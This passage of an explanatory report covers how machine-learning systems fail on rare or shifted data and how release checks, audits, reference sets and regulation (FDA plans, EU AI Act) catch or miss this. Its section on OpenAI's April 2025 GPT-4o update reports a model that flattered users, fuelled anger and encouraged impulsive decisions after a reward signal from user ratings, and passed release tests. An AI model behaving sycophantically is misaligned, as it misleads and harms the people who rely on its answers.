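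In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The incident rate could have dropped sharply even so, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

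Waymo told the Austin station that its performance had improved materially. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) also reports Waymo's claim that it has had no citations since March, and notes that the inquiry is not a finding of fault. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars fail at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000.

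An Austin police official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 percent of drivers cited for passing a school bus in the first semester did not get a second citation. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is somewhat unfair, because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. Still, one person's mistake doesn't spread to other drivers, whereas a software release puts the same faults or improvements in every Waymo car.

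### Simulated and synthetic examples

Developers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen. If the card issuer adds 100 simulated examples of a rare fraud to its 10,000 payments, the fraud's share of the training data rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. The window formula no longer limits the number of examples. The issuer then has to correct the model's scores for the inflated share, or the model will flag far too many customers.

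Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show how this can work for storms. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to search for small changes in the initial conditions that would send it elsewhere. The altered storm turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other purposes.

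The method produces events that nobody has observed, but someone has to choose what to search for. The researchers had Sandy as a template. A bank that has never heard of a gang's new trick doesn't know what to simulate. The simulation must also be accurate for rare events, and there are few real cases to check it against.

Sun and colleagues doubt that generative AI models can supply the missing storms. Nobody has shown that these models can produce physically realistic extremes beyond those in their own training data, and repeated training on their output risks losing uncommon cases, as described earlier. They think physics-based simulation is more promising. Another common technique is to give extra weight to rare examples, but this only helps when the data contain some.

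Building known physics into the model that failed might not have rescued it. In a real tropical storm, wind speed and air pressure balance each other in a known way. FourCastNet's forecasts broke that balance near the storm's centre about equally whether or not the training data included strong storms, so the broken balance doesn't explain why one model failed and the other succeeded. *Hybrid* models go further by combining physical equations with machine learning. KIT's *Press Release 040/2026* (2026), on the study by Zhang and colleagues, lists them among the possible remedies, together with simulated extremes. The bank can't use a hybrid model, because fraud has no equivalent of the equations of motion.

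### Pooled data and broad pretraining

An event that is new to one organisation has often happened to another. If 100 card issuers of the same size pooled their latest 10,000 payments, they would have a million payments from the past ten days. On average, these would include ten examples of the one-in-100,000 fraud, and the chance of having none would fall from 90 percent for a single issuer to 0.005 percent for the pool. The pool would also contain no old data, unlike the window of nearly three years that one issuer would need to collect as many payments.

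Fast updating helps here. The first issuer a gang attacks gets no protection, but if it confirms the fraud quickly, the other 99 can retrain before the gang reaches them. The cyclone experiment suggests that learning from other members' cases works in part, since storms in one ocean helped the model forecast storms in another. It works less well if the members' customers and payment systems differ, and a mistaken label now reaches 100 models instead of one.

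Broad pretraining pools far more data. Developers train general AI models on text and images from all over the internet, and an operator can then adapt one to a particular task. Such a model can recognise a flooded road, a zebra-striped truck or a published type of scam even if the operator's own records contain no example. This is the best answer to Cummings's complaint that engineers must collect pictures of every partly hidden sign. It also weakens the argument against fast updating, because replacing an old general model with a newer one can help the system recognise events that the operator has never recorded.

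Pretraining doesn't remove the problem of rare facts, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the Good–Turing idea to language models, using facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to give false answers about at least 20 percent of them. A flooded road differs from a birthday because it resembles other flooded roads, but a gang's new method or the layout of one bank's database may be more like a birthday.

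A model could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this answer because it earns no marks, while a guess might earn one. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly concludes that driverless cars need a way to detect surprises so that they can stay safe while uncertain.

A system must also respond correctly to what it detects. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This restriction protected the fleet without new training examples while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

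## Why release checks miss degraded data, and which independent checks find it

Waymo's school-bus violations began with a software release. Most teams test a new version before releasing it. The bank, for example, tests each night's fraud model on rows it kept out of training, but wrong labels in those rows can make a worse model score higher than a better one.

### When the test set has the same fault

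Suppose the bank's test set holds 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Because of a backlog in the disputes office, 200 of the frauds, all gift card purchases, are labeled "legitimate". The training set has the same error, also affecting 20 percent of its frauds. The old model, trained before the backlog, catches every fraud and raises no false alarms. The new model has learned from the faulty labels to let these gift card purchases through.

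| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frauds caught | 1,000 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Recorded frauds caught | 800 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Flagged payments with a "fraudulent" label | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement with all recorded labels | 99.8% | 100% |

The release check would favour the new model, which misses a fifth of the fraud. Its perfect score means only that its predictions match the disputes office's labels. A larger test set from the same source would give the same wrong result more precisely.

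Random errors distort the comparison less. If the backlog had affected a random 20 percent of frauds of every kind, a model that caught 90 percent of all frauds would also catch about 90 percent of the recorded ones, so the test would still rank models sensibly. Training on this data would make the new model's fraud scores a fifth too low, so a payment with a 60 percent chance of being fraudulent would score 48 percent and fall below a 50 percent cut-off. But the model would also catch fewer of the recorded frauds, so the test would show the problem.

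Safety engineers separate the people who build a system from those who check it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) extends this to data by recommending that the checking team set its own data requirements and collect its own test cases. For the bank, that would work only if the checking team established the correct labels itself, for instance by phoning cardholders. If it took its labels from the same disputes office, it would repeat the error.

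### Small permitted losses that add up

A model can also get worse over a series of releases, even when the test labels are correct. Because scores vary by chance, many approval rules accept a new version that is not much worse than the current one. With a margin of 5 percentage points and plenty of test data, a version that is 1 point worse will usually pass. So will the next version if it is 1 point worse again, and after ten such releases the model is 10 points worse. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, which happens when a drug that is almost as good as the standard treatment becomes the standard for the next trial.

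*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the problem after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update medical AI under rules agreed in advance. The simulated diagnostic model started with a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) of about 79 percent each. The manufacturer kept proposing versions that lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each version looked like a fair trade-off, but any two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

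To pass, a version had to show in a statistical test that it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The policies differed in what they compared it with. After 200 rounds, the averages over 50 runs were as follows:

| New version compared with | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
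| Original version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Every approved version | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |

When each version was compared with the last one, the model lost about 7 points on both measures, more than the margin was supposed to allow. Comparing with the original prevented that, but it can let a model lose much of what it has gained. In a second simulation, the proposed versions first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The model started at 70 percent on both measures. It finished at 75 percent when the policy compared new versions only with the original, and at 80 percent under the other two policies.

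Fast updating did best in a third simulation, where the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of sound data. Approving every update without a test gave an average sensitivity of 92 percent over the run, against 83 percent for the strictest policy and 57 percent for no updates. The strictest policy caught up by the end, so its tests had mainly caused delay, which is worthwhile only if some updates are bad.

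Frequent updates also require frequent tests, and each test can approve an unacceptable version by mistake. If a test passes 5 percent of unacceptable versions, and a bank proposes one every night, the bank will approve about 18 a year. The strictest policy limits such errors by making each test harder to pass. Feng and colleagues concede that it cannot do so indefinitely without holding back good updates, and suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

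Those limits hold if patients and data sources stay the same. When Feng and colleagues let the relative merits of the versions change over time, the strictest policy averaged 69 percent, compared with 71 percent for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up paper, addresses this problem. It matters because models are usually updated to keep up with a changing world. The 2019 policies also depend on monitoring data that represent current patients, so they do not protect against errors like the bank's mislabelled gift cards.

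### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes how this version passed its checks.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

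The combined version then did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the new version.

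The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both largely measured whether users liked the answers. Unlike the bank's faulty labels, the clicks were probably accurate records of what people liked, but they were a poor measure of whether an answer was good for the person who got it. The offline tests did not depend on clicks, but they did not cover the fault. The testers used their own judgement, which was separate from the clicks and correctly suggested a problem.

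OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not shown how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The case also supports fast updating, since a company that needed months to replace a model would have left the sycophantic one in use for that long. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

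### Audit samples and how large they must be

An audit sample measures live accuracy directly. Suppose a hospital uses a model to read X-rays, and each week radiologists read a random sample of the same scans without seeing the model's answers. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases and the sample has *n* scans, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 200 scans and a true accuracy of 95 percent, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points. If the hospital investigates whenever measured accuracy is below 92 percent, a model that is still at 95 percent will cause a false alarm in about 2 percent of audits, or roughly once a year. If accuracy has fallen to 90 percent, each audit has about a four in five chance of detecting the drop. At ten minutes a scan, each weekly audit takes 33 hours. The required sample hardly depends on the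 number of patients, so the audit takes about as long at a large hospital as at a small one.

Detecting a 1-point fall in accuracy as reliably as a 5-point fall takes 25 times as many labels, or 5,000. The radiologists' own mistakes have less effect on the measured fall. If they mislabel 2 percent of scans at random on a yes-or-no question, a model that is 95 percent accurate will appear to be about 93 percent accurate, but a 5-point fall will still show up as 4.8 points.

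*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that hospitals find it hard to track accuracy over time because someone has to keep labelling new cases. In some tasks, nobody can label a case until its outcome is known. An investigator can check yesterday's payment for fraud by asking the cardholder, but no expert can say today whether a borrower will default in two years.

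Random samples also measure small groups poorly. A group that makes up 1 percent of cases will have about two members in a sample of 200. To measure accuracy within the group to the same 1.5 points, an auditor needs about 20,000 random cases, or 200 cases drawn directly from the group. Failures in the group can be easy to miss in the overall figure, because a model that starts getting every case in the group wrong loses at most 1 point of overall accuracy.

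The gift card purchases in the earlier example are such a group, making up 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 daily payments. After the gang arrives, half of these purchases are fraudulent. A random sample of 200 payments would then contain one fraudulent gift card purchase on average, which proves little. A sample of 20 gift card purchases would contain about ten frauds. Before the gang arrived, four out of five such samples would have contained none.

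The bank can find this only if it looks at gift cards. It could divide its payments into 100 merchant types and audit 20 payments from each, which would take about 330 hours, then weight the results by each type's share of payments to estimate overall accuracy. This works if merchant type happens to separate the affected payments from the rest. According to *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, the attributes that define a vulnerable group are often unmeasured or unknown. Its example is an eye-disease model that hospitals with poorer imaging equipment end up using more than other hospitals do.

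### Fixed reference cases

A team can also keep a set of carefully labelled reference cases that it never uses for training, and test every new version on them. If the bank had set aside 1,000 frauds with confirmed labels before the disputes backlog, including 200 gift card frauds, the new model would have missed those 200 and failed the check. These reference cases also expose software faults and the kind of collapse that test-time adaptation can cause. The results arrive within minutes, soon enough for a nightly update.

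A reference set cannot show that the world has changed, because an unchanged model will always get the same score on the same cases, whatever is happening to live payments. If the right answer for some kind of payment has changed, a model that has learned the new answer will even lose marks on an old reference set. It is therefore better to have someone investigate a failed reference test than to let it block an update automatically.

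If the bank stores the cases as finished rows, they bypass the supplier's feed, so running them cannot reveal that the feed has switched from dollars to cents. Sending test payments of known value through the whole live system would expose that fault.

A reference set becomes less reliable the more often a team uses it to select versions. Suppose a team makes 100 versions, all 95 percent accurate and with independent errors, and picks the one that scores best on 200 reference cases. That version will usually score at least 98 percent by luck. The effect would be smaller for successive nightly versions, which tend to make the same mistakes, but a team that selects versions nightly still needs fresh cases sooner than one that selects yearly.

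### Comparing versions before a full release

A team can limit the harm from a bad version by giving it a small share of the traffic first and keeping the old version ready. This exposes crashes and absurd outputs quickly, but not missed fraud. If the bank sends 1 percent of its payments to the new model, about two of its 198 daily frauds go there, or 14 a week. A model that misses an extra fifth of the fraud would let through about three more a week, which is too few to stand out, and the disputes would take a month or more to arrive.

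The bank can learn more by running both versions on every payment and letting only the old one make decisions. When the two versions disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. Any difference in their accuracy therefore comes from the payments on which they disagree, so the bank needs to label only those. In the example with the mislabelled test set, the versions disagree about 200 payments out of 100,000, all of them gift card frauds. An investigator could phone 20 of those cardholders in about three hours and would find that the old version was right every time, although the recorded labels would have shown the new version to be right.

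Comparing two versions of a model without checking either against real outcomes cannot reveal errors they share. If both miss a new kind of fraud, they agree, and nobody checks the case. Returning to the old version undoes a bad update, but it does not help when the old version is also wrong.

### Pausing the update

A check on the incoming data can stop a bad update before it starts. GATE, a method that Shankar and colleagues tested on Instagram data, does this for input columns. A count can do something similar for labels. If the bank normally confirms 198 frauds for each day's payments, chance alone will move that number by about 14 either way. A backlog that loses a fifth of them would reduce the count to 158, a drop of nearly three times the normal variation. A real fall in fraud could cause the same drop, so somebody has to call the disputes office before deciding whether to update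 the model.

A week's pause does the bank little harm, because its newest labels are already a month old. It would have done far more harm to a system like Instacart's during the panic buying of 2020.

### Abstaining and handing over

A model can also pass a case to a person or a simpler system instead of answering. If a phone call to a cardholder costs $10 and a missed fraud costs $50, the bank should call whenever the chance of fraud is above 20 percent. But the bank would take that chance from the model's own score. The gift card purchases score 1 percent, so nobody would call, although half of them are fraudulent. The Air Force program, with its 90 percent confidence, would have referred too few cases for the same reason.

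The National Academies therefore recommend a separate novelty detector for each machine-learning component, and another detector for when the system has left the conditions it was designed for. A driver-assistance system built for motorways in daylight and good weather could check its position, the light and the rain, and operate only in those conditions. When a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down to get a clearer view. A novelty detector might well have flagged the unfamiliar angle of the Air Force images, but it would miss the gift card purchases because they contain nothing new.

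These detectors also make mistakes. Neural networks tend to learn only the features that their task requires, so a detector that relies on those features can miss an object that is new in some other respect. Engineers estimate a detector's error rate by testing it on unfamiliar cases held back for that purpose. The estimate is valid only if those cases resemble the unfamiliar cases that arise after deployment, and nobody can check that beforehand.

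Handing decisions over to people also requires enough staff. If the bank referred 2 percent of its payments, it would have to make 2,000 calls a day, which would take about 40 full-time investigators at ten minutes a call. People make mistakes too, like the Waymo assistant who wrongly said that a vehicle was not a school bus. A simpler system can be cheaper. For example, the bank could limit each card to one gift card purchase a night. That would annoy some honest customers, but the rule would work the same way even if last month's labels were wrong.

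### Monitoring and updating in Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) combined monitoring with updating, using the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues built a model that predicted every 24 hours whether a patient on a general medical ward would die within two weeks. They trained it on records from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19. No doctor acted on the predictions, so the study does not show what would happen in a working hospital.

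The monitor needed no labels. Each day it tested whether the distribution of the model's outputs over the past 14 days differed from the reference period, and retraining began if it detected a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. Dasari's simulations, described earlier, favoured retraining on a fixed schedule over retraining in response to alarms, so the better policy seems to depend on the detector and the data.

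The best settings updated the model infrequently, once every 120 days, using the previous 60 days of data to allow for late labels. Longer training made the model overfit the recent patients and forget what it had learned from earlier ones.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Subasri and colleagues report that updating raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with the unchanged model during the pandemic, but elsewhere in the study the model scores between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main groups of diagnoses. A gain of 0.44 would put the unchanged model at about 0.43 or lower, which is worse than guessing, so the figure may be a misprint or measure something other than a simple difference. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same period they report results for, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

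The monitor found unannounced changes in the data. At one hospital, the number of BNP tests (a blood test for heart failure) changed in 2015 and the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed in 2018. The monitor detected both shifts, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. When two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, the monitor found no shift. A list of known equipment changes would therefore not have reliably shown which ones mattered.

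Deaths in hospital are also an unusually good label, because they are unambiguous and, for this model, the outcome is known within two weeks. In live use, successful treatment would alter those outcomes. The study lists feedback loops among the risks of continual updating and calls for tests in live clinical settings. The National Academies found little in the research literature, technical standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate machine-learning systems in operation.

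### What regulators require

The FDA's 2019 proposal has become a working procedure. The agency's final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, covers AI-enabled medical devices. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised a device with such a plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

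The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard reminder that its guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, so much depends on what each manufacturer writes in its plan and what the FDA accepts. A plan could require the manufacturer to compare every update with the original device as well as the last version, to guard against bio-creep. It could also specify who labels the test cases, to guard against contaminated test sets.

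Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops. It requires high-risk systems that keep learning after release to be built to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 43 resembles the American approach, because changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

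Article 72 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article does not prescribe an audit sample or any other particular measurement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason not to change old designs.

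The postponement does not mention the chapter that contains Article 72. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, therefore treats the monitoring duty as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. On that reading, a manufacturer must already check its device against requirements that will not apply to it for another two years. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

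None of this would require the bank to audit its fraud model. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud.
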